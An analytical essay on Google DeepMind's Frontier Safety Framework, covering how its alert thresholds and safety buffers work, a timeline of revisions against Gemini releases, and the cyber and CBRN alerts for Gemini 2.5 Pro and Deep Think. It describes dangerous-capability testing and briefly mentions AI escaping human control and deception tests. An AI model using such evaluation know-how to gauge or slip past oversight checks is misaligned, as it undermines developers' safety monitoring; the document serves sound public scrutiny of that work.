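# When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, and when Gemini models reached its alert thresholds

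## How the framework's thresholds and alerts work

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets out how the company detects and manages severe risks from its most capable models. The company has revised it three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Gemini models began to reach the framework's alert thresholds in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar documents, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, counts Google DeepMind as the third frontier developer to adopt one. Because the company writes the thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides what the results mean, it is fair to ask whether the rules changed before or after the models reached the thresholds.

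The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), covers a short list of dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats or cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Lesser harms, such as hate speech or bad medical advice, mostly fall under other Google policies.

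### From a threat scenario to a test

The chain starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who would do the harm, with what means, and through which steps. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers reviewed more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to the attacker's final actions inside it. One or two specialists per case then estimated what each phase costs and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. CBRN scenarios allow less of this analysis because there are few past cases to count, and Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm there highly uncertain. For AI research scenarios, it does not try to quantify the harm.

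The critical capability level, or CCL, is the minimum a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to end in severe harm if there were no safeguards. In cyber, the current CCL describes a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means the extra ability a model gives someone attempting harm, compared with having no generative AI. A CCL is a fairly vague one-sentence description, with no score attached.

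The scores come from early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities and measure how close a model is to a CCL. For Gemini 3 Pro, the main cyber test consisted of 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The model could execute commands, run Python scripts and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it. This generous scoring is sensible because Google DeepMind wants to know what people could build with the model, which may go well beyond what the model does when someone simply asks it a question.

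People still have to judge whether a model's test score means it meets the written definition of a CCL. In cyber, specialists review the results and make that judgement. In AI research, Google DeepMind may also consider what it knows about how much AI is speeding up its own research, on the grounds that outsiders are unlikely to push a model much harder at that task than Google does. When a report says that a model did not reach a CCL in either area, that conclusion is an expert judgement.

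### The alert and the buffer

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level (CCL), and the distance between the two is the safety buffer. Models improve between rounds of testing, so a developer that waited for a model to reach the CCL might find out only after the model was trained, with the safeguards still unfinished.

In the first edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed for a buffer as wide as the interval between rounds of testing. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, a single measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. It wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within one such interval of the CCL.

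A year later, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short public document on the model's properties and tests, explained the reasoning behind the alert threshold. If a frontier model stays below the threshold, Google can assume that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the CCL. This relies on what Google calls approximate continuity, meaning that capability grows without sudden leaps. If a model's capability does leap, Google runs tests outside the regular schedule.

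When a model reaches the alert threshold, this reassurance about the next model no longer holds. An alert is a tentative forecast and does not establish that the present model has reached the CCL or that the next one will. On the same model card, Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cyber CCL but not the CCL itself.

This example uses invented numbers, not Google's. A cyber test is scored from 0 to 100%, and experts judge that a model at the CCL would score near 80%. The alert is set at 60%, which leaves a buffer of 20 points. Models are tested every three months.

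Now a new model scores 63%, which reaches the alert but is 17 points short of the CCL. If scores are rising by 4 points a month, the model tested in the next round, three months later, will score 75% and still be below the CCL. If they are rising by 6 points a month, it will score 81% and be past the CCL. Nobody knows in advance which rate will hold, so the developer has those three months to prepare safeguards in case it is the faster one.

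The buffer also has a breaking point. It works only if a model that just misses the alert cannot pass the CCL before the next test. With progress of *r* points a month and *T* months between tests, that means:

*r* × *T* ≤ 80 − 60

When tests are three months apart, *r* can be at most about 6.7 points a month for an alert to reliably come before the CCL. If *r* is 8 points a month, a model could score 59% and set off no alert, and its successor three months later would score 83%, passing the CCL without an earlier warning.

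The developer can fix this by testing at least every two and a half months, since progress of 8 points a month would use up the 20-point buffer in that time. Or it can keep testing every three months and lower the alert to 56%, which widens the buffer to 24 points. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust alert thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

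The 80% figure is the least certain number in the example because it is an expert guess at which test score matches a vague written description. If the true level is closer to 70%, the buffer is only 10 points, and the fastest tolerable progress drops to about 3.3 points a month, even with the same test and alert. Real scores also do not rise at a steady rate, since a fixed set of challenges eventually runs out of hard ones. Google DeepMind commissioned a harder set of cyber challenges because it expected Gemini models to outgrow the old one.

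Public descriptions differ on how wide the actual buffers are between the alert thresholds and the CCLs. In May 2025 Google described the thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs, but Google DeepMind places them "marginally earlier" in the glossary of version 3.1. Neither description includes a number, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation above for any actual alert.

Google DeepMind also uses a finding between "alert reached" and "CCL reached". When it cannot exclude the possibility that a model has reached a CCL, it records that it "cannot rule out" the level and applies mitigations accordingly. It explains this as a safety margin for the limits of its tests and scenarios. Unlike an alert, which concerns later models, this finding applies to the model being tested.

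### From an alert to a release

When a model reaches an alert threshold, the framework calls for a response plan. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind bases the plan on an assessment of how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, consulting outside experts where needed. After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, Google described a plan to test more often and speed up work on mitigations.

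Mitigations come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals a copy may be able to strip out its safeguards. The framework grades this protection in security levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Deployment mitigations address misuse of the model through Google's products. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users, suspending accounts and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

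The difference between an alert and a CCL matters most in practice at the next step, approval. An alert does not block a release. Under version 3.1, if Google DeepMind finds that a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, it treats the severe risk as acceptable and may deploy the model. Those levels now include tracked capability levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on this basis under the previous version, although the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber.

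Before Google DeepMind externally releases a model that has reached a CCL for misuse, deployment mitigations must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the model's severe risks have been reduced enough, must support that conclusion. In making this argument, Google DeepMind may consider competitors' public models. If one is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another model with that capability adds less risk.

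Under the other condition, Google must either protect the model's weights at the recommended security level or judge their protection adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what other developers give to similar models. The second option gives Google considerable discretion.

In both version 2.0 and version 3.1, the bodies that give approval are internal to Google. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave examples of those that would approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In version 3.1, a release needs the consent of "the appropriate governance function".

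### Which dates are public

Judging whether the framework changed before or after a model approached its thresholds requires choosing which dates to compare. The dates of model releases, reports on test results and new editions of the framework are public, though sometimes only to the month. The periods when models were tested and editions were drafted are mostly not public.

The exact dates of testing and drafting are not public, but testing must come before the report on it, and drafting before publication. The public dates therefore show the latest that each could have happened, but very little about the earliest. A model's release date is also a poor guide to when it was tested. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development and ran some evaluations on "a similar earlier version" of the final model. Under version 3.1 of the framework, it may give a model to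 a small group of trusted testers without the full assessment if the internal reviewers accept the risk.

Version 3.0 came out in September 2025 and the Gemini 3 Pro report in November. Google DeepMind may have tested the model against thresholds it had already set, or it may have had early results for the model while it was still finishing the new thresholds. The public dates are consistent with both explanations. There is direct evidence that testing and revision have overlapped at least once. In its post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had already used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0, and presented the new edition as a result of that work and of talks with outside experts.

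The table gives the public dates in order. The framework dates come from the list on Google DeepMind's website. The days for the two Gemini 2.5 Pro versions come from Google's labels for them, 03-25 and 05-06.

| Date | Event | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Framework version 1.0 | Publication |
| 4 February 2025 | Framework version 2.0 | Publication |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Release |
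| 6 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Release |
| 9 May 2025 | Updated model card for both Gemini 2.5 Pro versions | Report |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Release |
| 22 September 2025 | Framework version 3.0 | Publication |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro and its safety report | Release and report |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Release |
| 17 April 2026 | Framework version 3.1 | Publication |
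| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, restricted access | Release |
| 13 October 2026 | Google's post on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon | Report |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. The model card of 9 May 2025 replaced an earlier one, so the public may have learned of the cyber alert before that day. Version 3.1 had no separate announcement. Google DeepMind added a passage about it to the post from the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025), which still carries its original date. Argon came out in stages. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers the restricted release of 30 September, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) followed two weeks later.

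Version 3.1 is the latest known edition. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September 2026. The safety report on Argon is consistent with this. In passages quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google assesses the model against a tracked capability level, a category that version 3.1 introduced, although a later edition could have kept the term. It is not known whether a newer edition appeared in the last months of 2026. Google DeepMind has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the rules are failing, so the next review is due by April 2027.

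## Version 2.0 and the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, February to June 2025

In the earliest case on this timeline, the revision came before the alert. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro seven weeks later, on 25 March. More than three weeks after the release, Google told the public that the model had reached the alert threshold for one of version 2.0's new cyber levels.

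Version 2.0 came out months before Google announced the cyber alert, so its wording cannot be a reaction to that announcement. It could still be a reaction to something Google had seen in private, but this is harder for outsiders to judge because Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

### What an alert triggered under versions 1.0 and 2.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) tied testing to fixed intervals of effective compute and fine-tuning, which outsiders could at least try to check. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced these intervals with an intention to test the company's most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might be an exceptional jump over earlier ones. Testing after a jump is a sensible addition, because a model's abilities can rise sharply between scheduled tests. But without a stated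 interval, nobody outside Google could tell whether a round of tests was late.

Under both versions, a model that reached the threshold triggered a response plan. Version 2.0 added a step before the plan, still present in version 3.1, to assess how close the model was to the CCL and what risk it posed. For a model still far from the CCL, the plan might consist of extra testing. For most others, the company expected the plan to consist mainly of mitigations.

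The more important change concerns a model that reaches the threshold before its mitigations are ready. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development then, "or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise set of early warning evaluations. Version 1.0 therefore allowed Google DeepMind to respond with better testing instead of a hold.

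The promise had some force because, whichever option Google DeepMind chose, it had to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security mitigations, and that no model at a CCL would be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that a response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or development until suitable safeguards are in place, if the company judges that the readily available mitigations may not be enough for the risk. The earlier version used "would" instead of "may" and included a sentence about ensuring the outcome, which Google DeepMind removed.

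Version 2.0 kept the deployment half of the promise in another form. A model that had reached a misuse CCL could go into general availability only after a governance body inside Google had accepted a safety case for each CCL it had reached. The security half became weaker. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each misuse CCL, but Google DeepMind reserved the right to adjust these recommendations, for example if a model was not meaningfully more capable than others already widely available. It added that the recommendations would do limited good unless the whole industry followed them. That may well be right, but adjustable recommendations do not ensure that every model is protected by the time it reaches a CCL.

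For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change probably made little practical difference. Google responded to the alert with more testing and faster work on mitigations, and it could have justified much the same response under version 1.0's "additional protocols". The looser wording would matter more for a model that reached an alert while its safeguards were still a year away. Version 1.0 required Google DeepMind to do whatever was enough to stop such a model from reaching the CCL unprotected, while version 2.0 left that to the response plan.

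Neither version of the framework required Google to tell the public about an alert, including the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2024 the company was still "exploring internal policies" on whom to notify when a model reached a threshold. In version 2.0 it aimed to inform governments if a model had reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, a much more serious situation than an alert.

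### The cyber levels of version 2.0

Version 2.0 has two cyber CCLs. A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it "can be used to significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and this assistance leads to "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if people can use it to make complete attacks on poorly defended organisations far cheaper, for example by automating them fully.

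Google explained some of these terms in its model card of 9 May 2025. The cost reduction is relative to what an attacker would spend using the AI technology and tools of 2024. High-impact attacks include stealing or deleting sensitive information held by well-defended organisations, and causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so if an attack cost $1 million with the tools of 2024 (an invented figure), a model at the CCL would reduce that to $100,000 or less.

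The version 1.0 counterpart of the uplift level was Cyber Enablement Level 1, which described a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. For the new level, Google DeepMind instead had in mind "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could already mount such attacks and would now need fewer resources. There is no good way to say whether the threshold rose or fell, because a model might cut a professional group's costs tenfold without enabling an amateur to attack, or help amateurs a great deal and professionals only a little.

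The autonomy level looks easier to reach than before. Version 1.0 required a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, while version 2.0 mentions full automation only as an example of how the cost of attacks might fall. For both cyber levels, Google DeepMind recommended security in line with level 2 on the RAND scale. It argued against stricter security partly because cyber defence might improve along with the models, making the net harm from a model's theft uncertain.

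Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro against these definitions. Google DeepMind rewrote the one for the uplift level in September 2025.

### A release without a model card

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, it published no model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) explained in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* why critics saw this as a broken promise. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, and to include safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities. It made similar pledges under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

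A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are safety tests run by staff outside the model's development team to inform release decisions. The spokesperson had first sent this statement on 2 April, and a week later Google still had not published the model card. Google did not answer when the reporters asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing.

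Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In it, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the kinds of testing it had done, but gave no results from them and mentioned no alert. It promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing and still had not finished it. He thought it was also possible that Google had the results but was withholding them until the model was available to all its users.

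Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model family became fully available. This defence depends on treating a preview as less than a full release. The reporters mention neither an exemption for previews nor a deadline for the reports in the White House pledge. By mid-April people could use the model through Google's own products, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. The critics have the better argument, because a safety report is most useful to the public when the public starts using the model. Neither side could prove from the April card whether Google had finished its tests.

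### How the alert became public

The updated card of 9 May is 17 pages long and has a full section on the framework's tests. Google reports in the card that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but did not reach any of the framework's CCLs.

Google may have disclosed the alert earlier. On the May card, it wrote that it had corrected a figure showing the model's scores on AI research tasks and updated its results from the tests for deceptive behaviour. The card of 16 April contained neither, so there seems to have been another edition in between. The May card's main text covers the version of the model released on 25 March, including its alert, while separate paragraphs headed "Update" cover the version of 6 May. The main text was therefore probably public before Google added the updates.

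The safest estimate is therefore that Google added the alert to the model card between 17 April and 9 May. The card that Kahn and Nolan described on 17 April did not include it, but the card did by 9 May. People had been using the model for 23 to 45 days when Google first told them about the alert.

Google updated its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) on 27 June. The card refers readers to the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for further details. The report repeats the alert finding and adds new cyber scores. It gives June 2025 as its time of writing, but the preprint is dated 7 July, about two months after the alert was first announced.

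The May card also answered much of the complaint about thin content. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what developers publish about such tests, reports, as Google does, that the model reached neither cyber level but crossed the uplift alert threshold. In a July 2025 assessment, Future of Life Institute rated the card's cyber section highly detailed. It counted eight pages on severe risks, compared with 16 in OpenAI's document on o3 and o4-mini and 36 in Anthropic's on Claude 4. For chemical and biological tests, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) places the Gemini 2.5 Pro report among the most detailed of that spring. By mid-2025, the stronger complaint against Google was about lateness.

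### The cyber tests and their scores

Google tested the model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. Google rated challenges as easy if they were at the level of a college student, medium for a graduate student and hard for an experienced cybersecurity professional.

Google used two sets of challenges. It called the older one its autonomous offence suite and used it only for Cyber Autonomy Level 1. A model that does badly on this suite probably cannot automate a whole attack. Google explained that a bad score is much weaker evidence against uplift, because the model could still speed up human attackers in phases the suite does not cover.

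To estimate uplift, Google used a newer benchmark. Its researchers studied real attacks, consulted experts and identified four skills that attackers need: finding information about a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. They then matched challenges from an outside vendor to these skills. Google treated the result as a stand-in for uplift, reasoning that a model that automates even part of this work could save attackers resources. The May card gives the number of challenges as 50, but the scores on it add up to 48, the number in the technical report.

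| Test | Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Source | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence suite | 25 March | Google, May card | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Offence suite | Up to 5 June | *Gemini 2.5* | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Newer benchmark | 25 March | Google, May card | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Newer benchmark | 6 May | Google, May card | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
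| Newer benchmark | Up to 5 June | *Gemini 2.5* | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

By June the offence suite was of little use for telling one Gemini generation from the next, because the models solved nearly everything in the easy and medium parts and almost nothing in the hard part. The newer benchmark still showed a difference. The model solved a third of its hard challenges in the March version and half in the June results, and the paper *Gemini 2.5* called its ability on these challenges "surprisingly high".

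Differences in the number of attempts may explain some of that rise, because a model needed only one success to solve a challenge, as in the later Gemini 3 Pro tests. In the technical report's results for the newer benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, and the other models had 10 to 30. The May card does not give the number of attempts behind its scores.

More attempts raise the score even when the model stays the same. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is:

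1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving a hard challenge on each attempt. It then has a 26% chance of solving it within 10 attempts, 60% within 30 and 78% within 50. On a set of only 12 hard challenges, a difference in the number of attempts could easily account for two extra solves and make Gemini 2.5 Pro look further ahead of older models than it was. Comparisons between runs are unreliable unless every model gets the same number of attempts.

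### Why Google judged the level unreached

On the May card, Google briefly explained its finding on Cyber Uplift Level 1. The model had improved at several phases of real attacks, but it still struggled with most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real situations, and it lacked some of the skills needed for real operations. Its score was high enough to pass the alert threshold, however, and Google thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach the CCL.

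The technical report makes the same argument with a smaller margin. The model was now solving half of the hard challenges, so the report says it failed "many" of them rather than "most". *Gemini 2.5* still concluded that no version up to the 17 June one had reached any CCL.

Cyber Uplift Level 1 is defined by a tenfold fall in attackers' costs, but the benchmark counts solved challenges, so the inference from one to the other is weak. A model that solves half the hard challenges might save professional attackers very little if a real attack depends on steps in the unsolved half, or a great deal if they can do those steps themselves. Google recognised this problem when it set aside its older suite as evidence about uplift. It did not estimate how much Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the cost of an attack, or say how many solved challenges would have meant reaching the CCL.

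Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2025. In the copy of the post on AI Lab Watch, he argues that the companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety, especially for cyber and biological threats. He also thinks their tests understate what the models can do. The complaint about missing explanations is fair for the cyber finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's conclusion may well have been right, but readers have to trust that the results support it.

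Google gave some description of where the alert threshold for AI research lay, but no comparable description for cyber. *Gemini 2.5* defines the AI research threshold as a particular average score on a set of research tasks, set above human performance because the tasks were short and suited AI systems unusually well. It does not disclose the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, and the model stayed below the alert.

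According to *Gemini 2.5*, independent groups spent some weeks testing whether the 6 May version of the model could improve or speed up cyberattacks. They built simulated company networks with realistic weaknesses, and in some tests added defences that the model had to overcome. They found it capable at cybersecurity tasks and much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's own specialists then rated how serious the findings were and noted whether any crossed a CCL. The independent groups did not test the final version that went into general availability.

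### The response plan

Google said it planned to respond by testing models' cyber capabilities more often and speeding up work on mitigations. It repeated a subset of the cyber tests on the new version released on 6 May, six weeks after the previous version. It did not repeat the tests in the other risk areas, arguing that the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas, so the May version was unlikely to reach a CCL.

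The alert system worked roughly as Google had designed it. Tests of Gemini 2.0 had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, and Google judged that the new model reached an alert threshold but no CCL. Google relied on the buffer when a model stayed below the alert thresholds, and tested again when a model reached one. In May Google wrote that it "can assume" the next models will stay short of a CCL if the current one sets off no alert. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, is a little more cautious, saying only that the next models are "unlikely" to reach one.

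Google's mitigation plan is much harder to trace. Google wrote on the May card that it had already accelerated its efforts and was "putting in place" the plan, and the technical report uses the same phrase a month or more later. In describing the alert, neither document identifies the mitigations, gives a date for finishing them or names the body that approved the plan, although version 2.0 required such approval. Google released the May version and then the generally available one with the alert in force, and there is no sign that it held either back.

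None of this breached version 2.0, under which a hold was optional and an alert did not block a release. But it left outsiders unable to judge whether the alert would serve its purpose, which is to have safeguards ready if the next model reaches the CCL.

### How the delay affects the order of events

Because Google reported the alert late, the date of the finding is unclear. Google may have known about the alert before it released the model on 25 March. If so, the framework allowed the release, but Google then left a known alert off the April card. It may instead have found out between the release and 16 April, which would mean that it released the model before completing these tests and still published a card without the result. Or the result may have come after 16 April. The April card would then have left nothing out, but Google would have been testing for severe risks more than three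 weeks after the public began using the model.

Google's statements do not show which of these happened. In giving an assurance about testing before release, the spokesperson named development and assurance evaluations. On the April card, Google listed the framework's tests as a separate category under a sentence describing a range of evaluations "held prior to release", which suggests it had at least begun them by then. On the May card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" from the corresponding sentence and moved the framework's tests out of the list. This removed the only published phrase that placed these tests before the release, but it may be ordinary editing and is not an admission that the tests came later.

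The uncertainty also makes Google's response harder to judge, because when Google wrote in May that it had accelerated its mitigations, it might have been working on them for two months or two weeks.

The alert could have influenced version 2.0 only if Google had results from an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro before 4 February, at least seven weeks before the model's release. That is possible, since developers often test models while still training them, but nothing Google published suggests it happened. The paper describing the newer cyber benchmark did not appear until March, which is only weak evidence against it because Google may have used the benchmark internally before then. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert even under the new uplift level, so if anyone wrote that level to prevent one, it didn't work.

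Version 2.0 already allowed Google DeepMind to adjust alert thresholds without publishing a new edition of the framework. The company published the definition of Cyber Uplift Level 1 before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has never published the score that would trigger the alert below that level. Only Google knows whether it had fixed that score before it saw the results.

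## The CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025), on 1 August 2025. The same day, Google reported that the model had triggered its second alert, this time for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The cyber alert from Gemini 2.5 Pro was still in force.

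Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same CBRN danger a few months earlier and found it below the alert threshold. Version 2.0 of the framework applied to both models, so the written definition of the danger was the same, but the models and the tests differed.

### Version 2.0's definition of the CBRN level

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind set a single CCL for CBRN, called CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if people can use it to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", leading to a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that serve both legitimate research and weapons work. A footnote gives the example of a self-replicating agent, which would be something like a virus.

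The footnote also sets the baseline as an attacker who uses no generative AI, whereas the baseline for the cyber uplift level was the AI tools of 2024. Without generative AI in the baseline, dangerous help from a new model counts in full, even if older models already gave the same help.

Version 2.0 has no definition of "low-resourced", "significantly" or "substantial", so experts had to decide what they meant in practice.

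### What Google claimed about Deep Think

Google stated on the model card that Deep Think "has reached the early warning alert threshold" for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself, and that it needed further study to make a final assessment.

Google was sure that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but unsure whether it had reached the CCL, the more serious level above it. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* mistakenly reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, and described that threshold in words that fit the CCL.

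*Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Google's release post of the same day, mentions "planned mitigations for critical capability levels" and links to the model card, but does not mention an alert.

Version 2.0 did not include a "cannot rule out" finding for misuse, but Google now had a model that had reached the alert threshold and might already have passed the CCL.

Google chose to treat the model much as if it had reached the CCL. Before the launch, Google prepared a safety case, which Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed. Version 2.0 required this only for a model that had reached a CCL and was going into general availability, which excludes releases with significant restrictions on users or use. Deep Think was available only to Google AI Ultra subscribers, with a fixed number of prompts a day. Google could have argued that neither condition applied, and it deserves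 credit for not doing so.

### Why Google tested this variant separately

Deep Think spends much longer on each question than other Gemini 2.5 models. It generates many ideas in parallel, then revises or combines them before answering. Google also gave it extra reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results, so that it would use this longer reasoning well.

Google reported that Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7%, enough for a bronze medal, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

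Google wrote that Deep Think was the kind of exceptional jump in capability that version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework singled out for testing, so Google ran its full set of tests. Without that rule, it could have skipped the CBRN tests, as it had with the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the model card of 9 May, Google wrote that its results made it confident that models developed before the next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach the CBRN level. Twelve weeks later, it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that level.

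The safety buffer gave Google no time to prepare, because when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the first CBRN alert, it was already unclear whether the model had reached the critical capability level. Google gained time to prepare by releasing the model later.

### The evidence behind the alert

The evidence on the card was mostly qualitative. Google also used three sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, written by outside groups, and Deep Think beat the previous best Gemini model on all of them. Google treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a high score doesn't establish much about the risk, though a low one is reassuring.

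Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that AI systems were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. Google used an early version of one exception, the Virology Capabilities Test.

Google's second method was to ask the model open-ended questions about single steps toward an attack and have specialists judge how accurate, complete and usable the answers were. The questions ranged from what a beginner might ask to what only someone with a PhD and years of experience could answer. They covered biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not chemical ones, which Google left to outside testers.

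Deep Think's answers to these questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not reliably guide an attacker through every difficult step.

Google based the alert mainly on the model's general capabilities and a third method, red-teaming, in which experts probe a model as an attacker would. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through specific scenarios covering everything a low-resourced attacker would need. Google then asked them how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

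Google did not publish the experts' estimates, but it disclosed that they disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. This disagreement can greatly affect estimates of how much risk the model adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two experts agree a model triples an attacker's chances. If one thinks the chance without the model is 1 in 100, the model adds 2 in 100. If the other thinks it is 1 in 100,000, the model adds only 2 in 100,000. Version 2.0 does not specify whether a "substantial increase in ability" means the tripling or the added chance.

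Groups outside Google were still testing the model at launch. In their interim results, Deep Think planned better than before and sometimes gave specific, usable technical help. It also made occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice. These mistakes are evidence against the model having reached the CCL, because a low-resourced attacker would likely miss them. Google added that real attacks need restricted materials and specialised skills, and often fail. It kept the details of its scenarios secret to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check which steps the model helped with.

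The tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and technical setup from the version subscribers received. Google did not think the differences affected its assessment. It also ran the capability tests without the new safeguards, so the results show what the model could do before Google restricted it.

### What had changed since Gemini 2.5 Pro

The table compares the CBRN results on the two cards. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are for the version of 25 March.

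| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 9 May 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Better than all earlier Gemini models | Better than all earlier Gemini models |
| Open-ended questions | Some answers potentially usable, but no reliable help through every key step | Much the same, with some answers also "practically realistic" |
| Red-teaming by experts | None reported | 15 experts |
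| Uplift over web searches | "Incremental" | "Substantial" in some parts |
| Alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| CCL | Not reached | Not determined |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think look most alike on the tests Google ran on both. Google had written in May that 2.5 Pro might lower barriers for low-resourced attackers at several stages, and its description of the open-ended answers hardly changed between the two model cards. The main difference is the red-teaming, which Google said it added for Deep Think. Google also wrote in August that its "evolving evaluations process" had made it better at spotting significant uplift.

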